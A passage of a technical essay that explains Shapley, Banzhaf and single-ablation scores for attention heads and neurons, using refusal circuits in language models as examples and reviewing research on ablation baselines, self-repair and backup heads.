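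Replacing a game with its dual swaps p and 1 − p. This reverses the curve but leaves the Shapley and Banzhaf values unchanged, because both treat its two halves alike. A score that treats the halves differently can distinguish the two-head models. The biased Banzhaf value that Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues used on LeNet5, with p = 0.225, would give each head 0.225 if refusal needs both and 0.775 if either suffices. That may suit somebody choosing a few neurons to keep, but not somebody looking for single points of failure, because the heads get the lower score when losing either one stops refusal.

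Semivalues are scores that keep most of the Shapley value's properties but need not add up to the total. Dubey and colleagues prove that every semivalue that works for any number of players is a weighted average of this curve, with its own weights on the values of p.

Two models can have the same complete curve for every component and still behave differently when components fail. Suppose four heads produce refusal, and one model refuses if heads 1 and 2 are both active or heads 3 and 4 are both active. Another model refuses if heads 1 and 3 are both active or heads 2 and 4 are both active. Each head's curve is p(1 − p)² + 2p²(1 − p) in both models, so every semivalue is the same, and all the single-ablation effects are zero. But if heads 1 and 2 fail together, the first model still refuses and the second doesn't, a difference that only a joint ablation can reveal.

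*What Semivalues Cannot See* (2026) recounts a proof that such pairs of games exist only with four or more players. It also calculates how much of a game all the semivalues together can capture. Most of the classical games it examines score above 0.90 on this measure, while a random game scores 0.089. Trained networks differ from random games, so they may score much higher than 0.089, but the classical games don't show how much higher.

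### Do the scores measure importance?

Other critics object more broadly that a Shapley value has no clear meaning as a measure of importance. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out that each marginal contribution measures the difference a player makes to one particular coalition. They doubt that averaging these contributions is a sensible way to summarise them, since people usually care about some comparisons far more than others.

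In one example, a species of beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. The temperature is necessary and neither mutation is, so people prefer to explain the long wings by the temperature. With the three causes as players, the temperature gets a Shapley value of 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, the same split as in Shapley's glove market. The necessary cause ranks first here. But the scores are the same in the dual game, where the temperature alone is enough, as are the two mutations together, and no single cause is necessary. So a high rank alone is not evidence that a cause is necessary.

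Kumar and colleagues also cite a study of data scientists by Kaur and others. Many participants misunderstood what their Shapley-based tool computed, but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

In *Feature Importance*, the statisticians Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and they see no reason to think that a feature with ten times the score of another is ten times as important. A leave-one-out score is easy to interpret because it is the increase in prediction error when one feature is removed. The Shapley value averages that increase over many smaller models, most of which predict badly, and Verdinelli and Wasserman question why a feature's effect in those models should matter. They recommend a modified leave-one-out measure for general use.

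The question about bad models applies just as strongly to components, since ablating thousands of filters at random produces networks that nobody would use. The objection about correlated input features matters less here. When features are correlated, one that the model doesn't use can get a positive Shapley value under some value functions, because it carries information about one that the model does use. Ablation intervenes on the network directly, so a component whose output affects nothing gets zero. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) finds that features irrelevant to a prediction can have non-zero scores and that relevant ones can score zero. Its definition of relevance also concerns input features, so its examples are weaker evidence about heads and neurons.

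Leaving one part out can also mislead. Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge that when two features are perfect copies of each other, both score zero, as heads A and B do in the either-suffices model. The single-ablation effect correctly measures what happens if one head alone fails, but that is not the only question worth asking about safety.

A common reply to the critics is to choose the weights to suit the question. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) shows that a large class of scores, including Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out scores, differ only in which behaviour they measure, how they remove a part and what weights they use to combine the results. Verdinelli and Wasserman themselves suggest giving more weight to accurate submodels. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe two large families of alternatives. In one, players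 still arrive in order, but the analyst can make some orders more likely than others, for instance by putting causes before their effects. The other divides each group's interaction term among its members in whatever proportions the analyst chooses.

Il Idrissi and colleagues give an example in which this helps. A model adds two inputs and ignores a third, which is correlated with the first. If the correlation is 0.8, the Shapley values assign 16% of the output's variance to the ignored input. An alternative called proportional marginal effects assigns none to the ignored input and half to each of the other two.

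The reply is persuasive, but it doesn't work for scores that must add up to the total, the one property Il Idrissi and colleagues think essential. In both two-head models the total is 1 and the heads are interchangeable, so any rule that divides the whole total and treats interchangeable heads alike must give each head 1/2. An analyst could drop the equal-treatment requirement and always add head A first, perhaps because it is in an earlier layer. All the credit would then go to B if refusal needs both heads and to A if either suffices. The models would get different scores, but in each model one of two equally useful heads would score zero.

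A simpler approach is to drop the requirement about the total and report two numbers for each component, its single-ablation effect and what it does alone, much as noising and denoising do. Measuring both for all n components takes only 2n + 2 coalitions, or 34,434 for all the filters of Inception-v3, and distinguishes a part the model needs from one that could do the job but isn't needed. It would not distinguish the two four-head models, because both numbers are zero for every head.

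## How do the measured quantity and the baseline change the score?

The examples so far started from a finished table of coalition values. To fill in such a table for a real network, an experimenter has to choose what to substitute for the missing components and what to measure afterwards. Both choices are made before any averaging, and neither the Shapley nor the Banzhaf formula corrects for them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to scores for input features, treats both as part of the value function, which it describes as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley attribution.

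### Five baselines, one head

Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the refusal margin on harmful prompts and 1 on benign ones, regardless of the other components. If the test set has equal numbers of each, the head adds 2 on average.

| Baseline | What would the margin be if the head... | Score on a harmful prompt | Score on a benign prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | contributed nothing at all? | 3 | 1 |
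| Dataset mean | gave its average output? | 1 | −1 |
| Resampling | responded to a random prompt from the test set? | 0 or 2, average 1 | −2 or 0, average −1 |
| Matched counterfactual | responded to a nearly identical prompt of the other kind? | 2 | −2 |
| Optimal constant | gave the one fixed output that best preserves the model's behaviour? | 1 | −1 |

The last row assumes that the experimenter judges preservation by the squared change in the margin, which makes the average the best constant. In a real network, later layers process the head's output in complicated ways, so the average and the best constant usually differ.

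Each score is correct for its own measured quantity and baseline. The 3 measures how much the refusal would weaken if the head output nothing, and the 2 measures how much the head helps the model tell harmful requests from benign ones. Averaging over coalitions doesn't remove the difference, because this head adds the same amount to every coalition. For each choice of quantity and baseline, its Shapley value, Banzhaf value and single-ablation effect all equal the number in the table.

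The mean also depends on the dataset. If the experimenter averages over harmful prompts only, the mean is 3 and the head scores 0 on every prompt. A head that pushes equally hard towards refusal on all harmful requests would look useless. Even with the mixed test set, its scores of 1 and −1 cancel if the experimenter averages them over all prompts.

### The optimal constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation: deletion, which removes the information the component carried about the prompt, and spoofing, which inserts false information. For example, if a head's output is replaced with its output on a prompt about other people, later layers may process the current prompt as if it were the other one, or receive contradictory signals unlike any that occurred in training.

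Their baseline aims to keep spoofing to a minimum. Let M(x) be the intact model's prediction on prompt x, and M(x, a) its prediction when the experimenter holds the component at the value a. The average damage done by a is

$$g(a)=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[L\bigl(M(x,a),\,M(x)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where L measures how far apart two predictions are. The optimal constant is the a that minimises g. Zero, the mean and resampling all pick a without looking at the current prompt, so the damage each does is g(a) averaged over the values it picks. An average can't be lower than the minimum, so the optimal constant does the least damage of any baseline of this type. The proof doesn't cover matched prompts, because they share most of their words with the original and the replacement may still carry useful information.

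Li and Janson compared the baselines on the name-picking task in GPT-2 small, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". They ablated attention heads and blocks of neurons one at a time.

| Baseline | Optimal constant's damage as a share of this baseline's (median component) | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
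| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched prompts | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, replacing the output with zero did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the optimal constant. The ranking of the components also changed, most under zeroing. These are effects of single ablations, not Shapley or Banzhaf scores, but they are a good reason not to compare scores from experiments with different baselines.

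The choice of baseline also affected whether a whole circuit, which researchers had earlier worked out by hand for this task, looked poor or close to the best available. When Li and Janson replaced everything outside the circuit using means, resampling or matched prompts, they could find smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than the handmade one. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss.

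The optimal constant has drawbacks for safety judgments. It measures the least damage that losing the component's information could cause, but an attacker who tampers with a head has no reason to choose the least damaging replacement. Li and Janson's loss also counts any change from the intact model's predictions as damage, so a head that supports refusal and a head that suppresses it can both score highly.

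Optimal ablation is also hard to use in a coalition game. The best constants depend on which other components are missing, and a Shapley estimate may need thousands of coalitions. Li and Janson call it intractable to optimise the constants afresh for every candidate circuit. An experimenter could fit one constant per component and reuse it throughout, but those constants wouldn't be guaranteed to do the least damage when several components are missing.

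### When zero and the mean disagree

In a 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the choice of baseline changed the direction of an effect as well as its size. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few *features*, which people can often interpret. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Setting one attention head's output to zero cut this feature's activation by 57%, while replacing the output with its mean raised the activation by 7%.

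This head appeared to drive the feature when the baseline was zero, but with the mean as the baseline, no head in the layer changed the feature by more than about 14%. For a different feature and head, both baselines produced a drop of about 30%, so the conflict isn't universal. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from a single run on one layer of one model.

Both results could be accurate. The feature may depend on a constant part of the head's output, which zeroing removes but replacing the output with its mean preserves. The zeroing itself may also have disrupted the model, a risk Fekete and Bjerva warned of. The two ablations alone can't separate these explanations.

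Some evidence suggests that scores can be more stable across baselines. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) score components by fitting a linear regression to the results of random ablations. This method is related to the Banzhaf calculation but uses coalitions with most components active. In an image network, they got similar scores whether they set components to zero or halved their activations, and the scores from halving predicted the effects of zeroing. But halving moves a component part of the way to zero, so the comparison provides little evidence about replacing activations with their means or with activations from other prompts.

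*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) estimates Shapley values for the nodes of molecular graphs and describes them as robust to the baseline, but its test is evidence only that the estimator works with each baseline tested. The estimates closely match the exact values computed with the same baseline, whether that baseline is zeros, means or ones. The values themselves could still differ between baselines. Filling in ones made the coalition values vary about 30 times as much as filling in zeros or means.

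### Most coalitions are unfamiliar to the model

Altering one head among hundreds may disturb a network only slightly, but in a typical Banzhaf coalition half of the components have altered outputs. Shah and colleagues found that ablating a random 15% of the components sharply reduced the accuracy of two ResNet image networks, though not of a vision transformer. Because they worried that a heavily ablated model would no longer be representative of the original, they ablated only 5–10% of the components in their main image experiments and 2.5% in language models.

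Restricting a Shapley or Banzhaf calculation in this way turns it into a different score. Both scores put most of their weight on networks that Shah and colleagues would mostly have avoided.

Even when every replacement value comes from a real prompt, the combination can still be unnatural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof. Suppose two neurons in one layer each output a number, and on real prompts the pair always lies within a distance r of a central point. Measured from that point, one prompt gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). A patch that takes the first number from the first prompt and the second from the other produces (r, r), which never occurs on real prompts because it is √2 × r from the centre, about 41% beyond the limit. The paper extends the result to cases where the real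 pairs fill almost any shape other than a box whose sides line up with the neurons.

A coalition game with a matched prompt as its baseline mixes component values from the two prompts. At most two of its coalitions are states the model could reach without intervention: the intact run and the run in which every component takes its value from the other prompt. With three components, the other six coalitions are mixtures, and with a hundred components, nearly all of the 2^100 coalitions are.

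An unnatural state isn't always misleading. Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural states harmless when it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious when it activates pathways that the model doesn't normally use. In the pernicious case, an intervention can produce the expected answer through a mechanism that plays no part in ordinary runs.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect when an intervention succeeds through a pathway that is normally inactive. They planted pathways that were inactive on every test prompt in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, then switched them off to see which interventions had depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, two standard measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying the successful interventions that relied on a planted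 pathway. Those interventions tended to lie closer to natural activations than the ones that didn't rely on one. Checking that replacement values look normal is therefore a poor safeguard.

Such pathways may be uncommon in models that nobody has tampered with. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on neurons working outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention on one grammar task. They had optimised that intervention while barring it from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Their check can miss cases where each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is abnormal. They also intervened at only one place at a time, so the low rates don't necessarily apply to coalitions with dozens of altered components.

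The strength of an ablation can also change how much components seem to interact. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, study a game whose players are the 16 most active features of a sparse autoencoder, with every coalition equally likely, as in the Banzhaf value. To remove a feature, they subtract its contribution from the layer's activations and leave everything else fixed, including the autoencoder's reconstruction error. When they subtracted only half of each contribution, the sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect better in eight of nine settings, so some of the interaction in a coalition game may come from the strength of the ablation.

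### A broken model can count as safe

It is dangerous to choose a value function that rewards a model for failing. Suppose a model has a language head and a refusal head. Without the language head it outputs nonsense, and without the refusal head it complies with every harmful request. One developer measures the share of harmful requests that get no harmful answer, and another measures the share that get a clear refusal.

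| Active heads | No harmful answer | Clear refusal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 |
| Language head | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal head | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| *Shapley value of the language head* | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| *Shapley value of the refusal head* | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With only two heads, the Banzhaf values equal the Shapley values. The first developer would conclude that the language head makes the model less safe. Removing it would leave the safety measure at its maximum, but the model would be unable to write a sentence. The problem grows with the number of components, because more of the coalitions are then too damaged to answer anything.

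The refusal margin has a milder form of this fault, because it can be high even when the most likely next token is gibberish. One remedy is to include ordinary performance in the value function, as Ghorbani and Zou did when they subtracted accuracy on unaltered images from an attack's success rate. Another is to check performance separately. Eswar and colleagues count refusal as installed only if the model still does well on benign tasks, and they compare ablations of equal size so that general damage cancels out.

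### Margins, thresholds and tasks

Whether components seem to cooperate can depend on the units of measurement. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the refusal margin, and the margin without them is −3. The margin is −1 with one head and 1 with both, so each head scores 2 and there is no interaction. But if the value function is 1 when the margin is positive and 0 otherwise, only the full model gets a 1, which matches the earlier model in which refusal needs both heads. If the margin starts at −1 instead, either head is enough to make it positive, which matches the model in which either head suffices. Each head still adds 2 to the margin, and scores 1/2 under the 0-or-1 value function in both cases.

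A margin measures how close the model is to changing its answer, which a count of refusals leaves out, but the count is closer to what a user experiences. Both come from the same ablated runs, so reporting both takes almost no extra work.

The scores also depend on the task. Dixit and colleagues also compared the scores of Mixtral's experts across tasks. In the first six layers, experts that scored highly on one task tended to do so on the others. In the later layers, the scores still agreed between tasks in the same subject, but much less between subjects. Arithmetic relied heavily on the middle layers, which contributed very little to recalling capital cities. By analogy, a head's score for refusing requests about weapons may be a poor guide to its role in refusing requests about fraud, which would have to be measured separately.

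### Scores that leave out the model's output

Some value functions measure a quantity inside the network rather than its output. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) ablates heads and blocks of neurons and measures the change along an internal direction associated with refusal. These measurements are single-ablation effects, not Shapley values. They can identify components that contribute to the direction, but whether the reply changes depends on how later layers use it.

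The entropy-based head scores mentioned earlier, from Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, involve no ablation at all. For each of 500 maths problems, Bouchaffra records which positions each head attends to most. A coalition's value is the joint entropy of these records, and the score is

$$\phi_i=H_i+\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}I(i;j),$$

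where H_i is the entropy of head i's record and I(i; j) is the information that heads i and j share. Bouchaffra presents this as a Shapley value with the interactions among three or more heads left out.

The second term has the wrong sign for this game. Suppose two heads always attend to the same positions, and each head's record has an entropy of 1 bit. The pair's joint entropy is also 1 bit, so each head's exact Shapley value is 1/2, but Bouchaffra's formula gives 3/2. The formula raises a head's score for duplicating another head when it should lower it.

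The entropies are also doubtful. In BERT's first layer, nearly every pair of heads shares about 6.215 units of information, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the highest value that 500 examples can give. Bouchaffra takes this as a sign of high redundancy, but a pair reaches this value whenever each head produces a different record for every example, even if the two heads are unrelated.

The scores had some practical use. When Bouchaffra removed the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 28.4 to 33.4. Removing random heads instead raised it to about 38. When he removed 12% or fewer, random removal sometimes raised perplexity less. The evidence comes from the removals themselves, which tested general text prediction, so it doesn't support a claim about which heads produce a safety behaviour.

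A score can also be a genuine Shapley value but for the wrong system. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measure how widely each head spreads its attention while a language model answers a question. They train a separate classifier to predict whether the answer is correct from these measurements, then compute SHAP values for the classifier. The players are named after attention heads, but leaving one out changes only the classifier's input, after the language model has already answered.

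A high score therefore means that a head's attention helps predict errors, but disabling the head might not change the answers. The score can still help with monitoring, which aims to notice errors rather than find their causes. Even for monitoring, the ranking of heads may be specific to one dataset. When Ostmeier and colleagues applied their classifiers to datasets not used in training, the learned weights predicted correctness no better than a plain average over all heads.

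## What happens to the scores when components cooperate or back each other up?

When components cooperate or back each other up, part of the behaviour belongs to the group rather than to any one member. Shapley and Banzhaf values still divide that part among the members, so a component's score mixes its own effect with its shares of the effects it has jointly with others. Game theorists have a standard way of separating the two.

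### Interaction terms

The *interaction term* of a group is the part of its effect that its smaller subgroups don't explain. For heads A and B, it is v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅). For a group T of any size, the calculation adds and subtracts the values of all its subgroups:

$$m(T)=\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,v(R).$$

Mathematicians call this Möbius inversion, and game theorists call the results Harsanyi dividends. A coalition's value is the sum of the dividends of all the groups inside it, so the dividends hold the same information as the full table of coalition values.

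The table below gives the terms for the three-head example, and the amount of each term that enters head A's scores.

| Group | Interaction term | In A's Shapley value | In A's Banzhaf value | In A's single-ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | −4 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| A and C | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| B and C | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
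| A, B and C | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 5/3 | 3/2 | 0 |

The term for A and B is −4 because each produces a margin of 4 alone, but they produce only 4 together. The term for A and C is −2 because C lowers the margin by 2 when A is active. The two pair terms involving C add up to −4, but C lowers the margin by only 2 when all three heads are active, so the three-way term is 2.

The Shapley value gives each member of a k-member group 1/k of the group's term, and the Banzhaf value gives each member 1/2^(k−1) of it. To see why, imagine a game with only one term, worth c, so that the value is c when all k members are active and 0 otherwise. A member adds c if the other k − 1 are already active, and adds nothing otherwise. In a random order, a given member comes last of the k with probability 1/k. If coin tosses decide which components are active, the other k − 1 are all active with probability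 1/2^(k−1). Every game is a sum of such one-term games and both scores are additive, so

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{m(T)}{|T|},\qquad \beta_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{m(T)}{2^{|T|-1}}.$$

The single-ablation effect includes in full every term that involves component i, because removing any member of a group removes the group's term. At the other extreme, the effect of component i alone includes only its own term.

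The Banzhaf value gives very little credit for cooperation in large groups. The members of a ten-member group together receive 10/512 of the group's term, or about 2%. The Shapley value distributes the whole term, but it splits a loss from redundancy equally among the members, just as it splits a gain from cooperation. Each head therefore scored 1/2 in both two-head models. If refusal needs both heads, each gets half of the pair's term of 1. If either head suffices, each gets its own term of 1 plus half of the pair's term of −1.

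### Removing a pair

The interaction terms also explain why the Shapley values of A and B, which sum to 10/3, overstate the loss of 2 from removing both heads. A joint ablation removes every term that involves A or B, counting each once, so the loss is 4 + 4 − 4 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 2. The two single-ablation effects add up to zero because they count the terms shared by A and B twice. The Shapley values assign C part of each term it shares with A or B, although those terms also vanish when A and B are removed. A developer who wants to know what the model loses without both heads has to ablate both or compute all the terms, which takes as many runs as the full table of coalitions.

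The sign of an interaction term depends on whether the calculation starts from the fully ablated model or the intact one. The terms above start from the ablated model and add heads. Many studies of language models instead start from the intact model and measure the damage from removing heads. Removing A or B alone does no damage, but removing both does 2, so their interaction is +2. The same backup relationship has an interaction of −4 when the calculation starts from the ablated model.

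### Self-repair in language models

Researchers first noticed backup heads in the name-picking circuit of GPT-2 small, where some heads became important only after other heads were removed. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation when they ablated whole layers and tested the model on factual prompts. They named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. The more general name for this compensation is *self-repair*.

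In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair by ablating single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They compared how much the correct next token's logit fell with the head's *direct effect*, the amount the head's output adds to that logit without passing through later components. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

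Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. For some tokens the compensation was larger than the loss, so the model did better without the head.

Some of this compensation comes from rescaling rather than from backup components. Before producing logits, a language model divides its activations by a measure of their overall size. Ablating a head often reduces that size, so the division amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on the tokens where a head's direct effect was largest, this rescaling made up for about 30% of that effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

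Neurons can also partly cancel a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neuron appears to make up for the other 0.7, even though it can't do the head's job.

In a coalition game that starts from the ablated model, both mechanisms produce negative interaction terms, just as a real backup does. In the example with the neuron, the head's own term is 1 and the pair's term is −0.7. A negative term is therefore a reason to look for a backup, but it doesn't prove there is one.

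### Conditional Co-Ablation

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for finding backups and tests it on the name-picking circuit. In this circuit, three *name-mover heads* copy the correct name to the output, and earlier research had identified eight backups. The test measures how much higher the model scores the correct name than the other name in the sentence, a margin of 2.57 in the intact model.

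| Heads ablated | Sum of the separate losses | Loss when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the three name-movers lowers the margin by only 0.28, although they directly contribute about 2.52 to it. The direct contribution of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rises slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39. The backups therefore account for only about half of the compensation from attention heads.

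The method, which Gong and colleagues shorten to CoAx, ablates every candidate head twice:

1. Ablate the candidate in the otherwise intact model and measure the effect.
2. Ablate the three name-movers, then ablate the candidate as well and measure its additional effect.
3. Subtract the effect in step 1 from the effect in step 2, and rank the candidates by the difference.

A backup has a small effect in step 1 and a larger one in step 2. A head that has the same effect in both steps gets a score of zero. In the three-head example, suppose A is the known main head. B's effect grows from 0 to 2 once A is removed, while C's stays at −2, so the method identifies B as the backup.

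Gong and colleagues measure effects on the model's whole next-token distribution, not only on the two names. For each ablation, they compute the variance of the changes in all the tokens' logits, weighting each token by its original probability. This measure ignores any shift that raises all logits equally, which wouldn't affect the output. Scoring all 141 candidates requires running the model in 284 ablated or intact states on the same set of prompts.

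Before the changes are turned into variances, the difference between a head's two effects is exactly the sum of all the interaction terms that link it to one or more of the removed heads, with the intact model as the baseline. The method therefore captures the combined interactions of pairs, triples and larger groups without computing each term. But it doesn't show which removed heads the candidate head was backing up, and terms with opposite signs can cancel.

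### Why the intact model can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some scores cannot detect a completely dormant backup. Their proof uses a small model whose output is

$$q+(1-q)\,b,$$

where q is 1 if the main component is active and 0 if it is ablated, and b is the same for the backup. A third component, n, has the same activation as the backup but connects to nothing.

While the main component is active, q is 1 and the output is 1 whatever b is. Ablating either the backup or the useless component n leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient of the output is zero for both. Any score calculated only from a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model must therefore be the same for both. Once the main component is removed, the output equals b, so it depends on the backup but still not on n.

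The proof does not cover Shapley or Banzhaf values, because computing either one includes coalitions without the main component. This model is the either-suffices example with a useless component, n, added, so both rules give 1/2 to the main component, 1/2 to the backup and 0 to n. Both therefore detect the backup, which is an advantage over single ablation and gradients.

The average still doesn't show that the backup matters only once the main component is removed. The equal scores also don't show which of the two performs the task in the intact model.

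A backup that acts only after several failures can look like a minor contributor. Suppose one head adds 1 to the refusal margin when three main heads are all off, and nothing otherwise. It comes before all three in a quarter of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/4. Its Banzhaf value is 1/8 because all three main heads are off in one eighth of the coalitions. A head that adds 1/4 in every coalition would have the same Shapley value, but would be of little use after the main heads failed because it would still add only 1/4.

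Researchers can recover some of this information from existing runs. Averaging a head's marginal contributions separately over coalitions with and without the suspected main heads would show whether the head is a backup. But many other heads are also off in those coalitions, so the result would still differ from that of Conditional Co-Ablation, which removes only the main heads.

### How well the method finds backups

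Gong and colleagues report how often each method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5.

| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Single-ablation effect | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name-movers, without the subtraction | 0.758 |
| Conditional Co-Ablation | 0.941 |

The subtraction matters because a head with a large effect after the name-movers are removed may have had one all along. The ranking is weaker at the very top, where only four of the eight known backups are among the first eight heads and about six are among the first 20.

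Two controls make it unlikely that the method merely finds heads that are sensitive to damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that disturbed the model about as much as the name-movers did. Removing these sets instead of the name-movers gave scores of about 0.40. They also held the rescaling step fixed to exclude the compensation that Rushing and Nanda had traced to it, and the score rose to 0.983.

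Some measurements on the intact model do detect these backups. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output correlates with that of the name-movers scores 0.93 without any ablation. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only information about one component at a time. Real backups are also not completely dormant. Rushing and Nanda report that some of the backup heads copy names on ordinary text even without ablation.

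To test whether the selected heads help compensate for damage, Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers while freezing the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact run, so that those heads couldn't respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the eight known backups were frozen and 0.27 for random heads, although the random result varied widely. This is good evidence that the selected heads take part in the compensation. It doesn't show that they are the best set, because freezing heads selected by gradient score lowered the margin by 1.36, and none of those heads were known backups.

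Gong and colleagues also tested whether a circuit responds to losing its name-movers as the full model does. For the circuit without backups, the gap between the two responses was 0.47. Adding the eight selected heads reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at about 0.50. Adding the heads with the largest effects after removal, without the subtraction, reduced it to 0.18. But ablating those heads together with the name-movers gave results much less like those of ablating the known backups. Narrowing the gap is therefore not enough to identify the right heads.

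The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the method's scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.123 with how much repair each head contributed. In eight other models, with up to about 8 billion parameters, removing the selected heads along with the main ones did more damage than removing random heads. In three of the eight, removing heads chosen by single ablation did even more damage.

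The method also requires the main heads as input, so a developer who doesn't yet know which heads produce refusal can't use it to find their backups. Gong and colleagues treat finding the main heads as a separate problem.

### Interactions inside a single-ablation effect

A single-ablation effect can also hide a large interaction between the component and the rest of the model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of noising a component into this interaction and the effect of denoising the component, which is roughly what the component does when everything else is corrupted. For head A in the three-head example, the noising effect is 0 and the denoising effect is 4, so the interaction is −4.

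GPT-2 small contains a case much like this. One name-mover head had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, 2.575. Its interaction with the rest of the model was −2.281, so noising it had an effect of only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Heads that detect the repeated name showed the reverse pattern. They did almost nothing when the other heads were in the corrupted state, but they mattered in the intact model, where other heads use what they detect.

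The size of the interaction depends heavily on the baseline. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small similarly, with a correlation of 0.919. When it used three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is bounded by how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves the rest of the model, and how sharply the later layers curve between the two states. A study that uses nearly identical prompts may therefore find few interactions because the change of prompt barely affects the model's activations.

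Four of the eight known backup heads behave like name-movers in the intact model. Three of those four don't seem to stand in for the name-movers, because they had about the same effect whether or not the name-movers were ablated. Other backups did respond to the ablation. One head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

These results are compatible with the Conditional Co-Ablation experiments, where the eight backups contributed more as a group, because the group total can rise even if some members don't respond. Some heads may also behave differently between the two studies because one used corrupted prompts as its baseline and the other used zeros.

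Interactions between large groups can be even stronger. Ablating the 26 heads of the name-picking circuit lowered the margin by about 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. The experiment did not include Shapley values, but values for all 144 heads with the same baseline would add up to 3.68, which is less than the drop from ablating the circuit alone.

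### Scores for pairs

An obvious remedy is to publish scores for pairs as well. An *interaction index* measures how much two components contribute jointly beyond the sum of their separate contributions, averaged over coalitions of the other components. For the two-head models, the index is 1 if refusal needs both heads and −1 if either suffices, so it distinguishes two cases in which the individual scores are the same.

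*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) shows that scores for pairs can fail in the same way when three components interact. In its example, the correct answer is 1 if an odd number of three random bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Knowing only two of the bits doesn't help predict the answer, because it also depends on the third. With squared error as the measure, the three-way interaction term has size 1/2, and the terms for single bits and pairs are all zero.

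Some indices give every pair a score of zero here, which hides the cooperation. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair a score of 1/4 in size, which suggests cooperation within pairs that achieve nothing by themselves. Aghilar and colleagues state that this result applies to a particular kind of game and is not a general impossibility. The problem also comes from stopping at pairs, because a full list of interaction terms would show 1/2 for the three bits together and nothing else.

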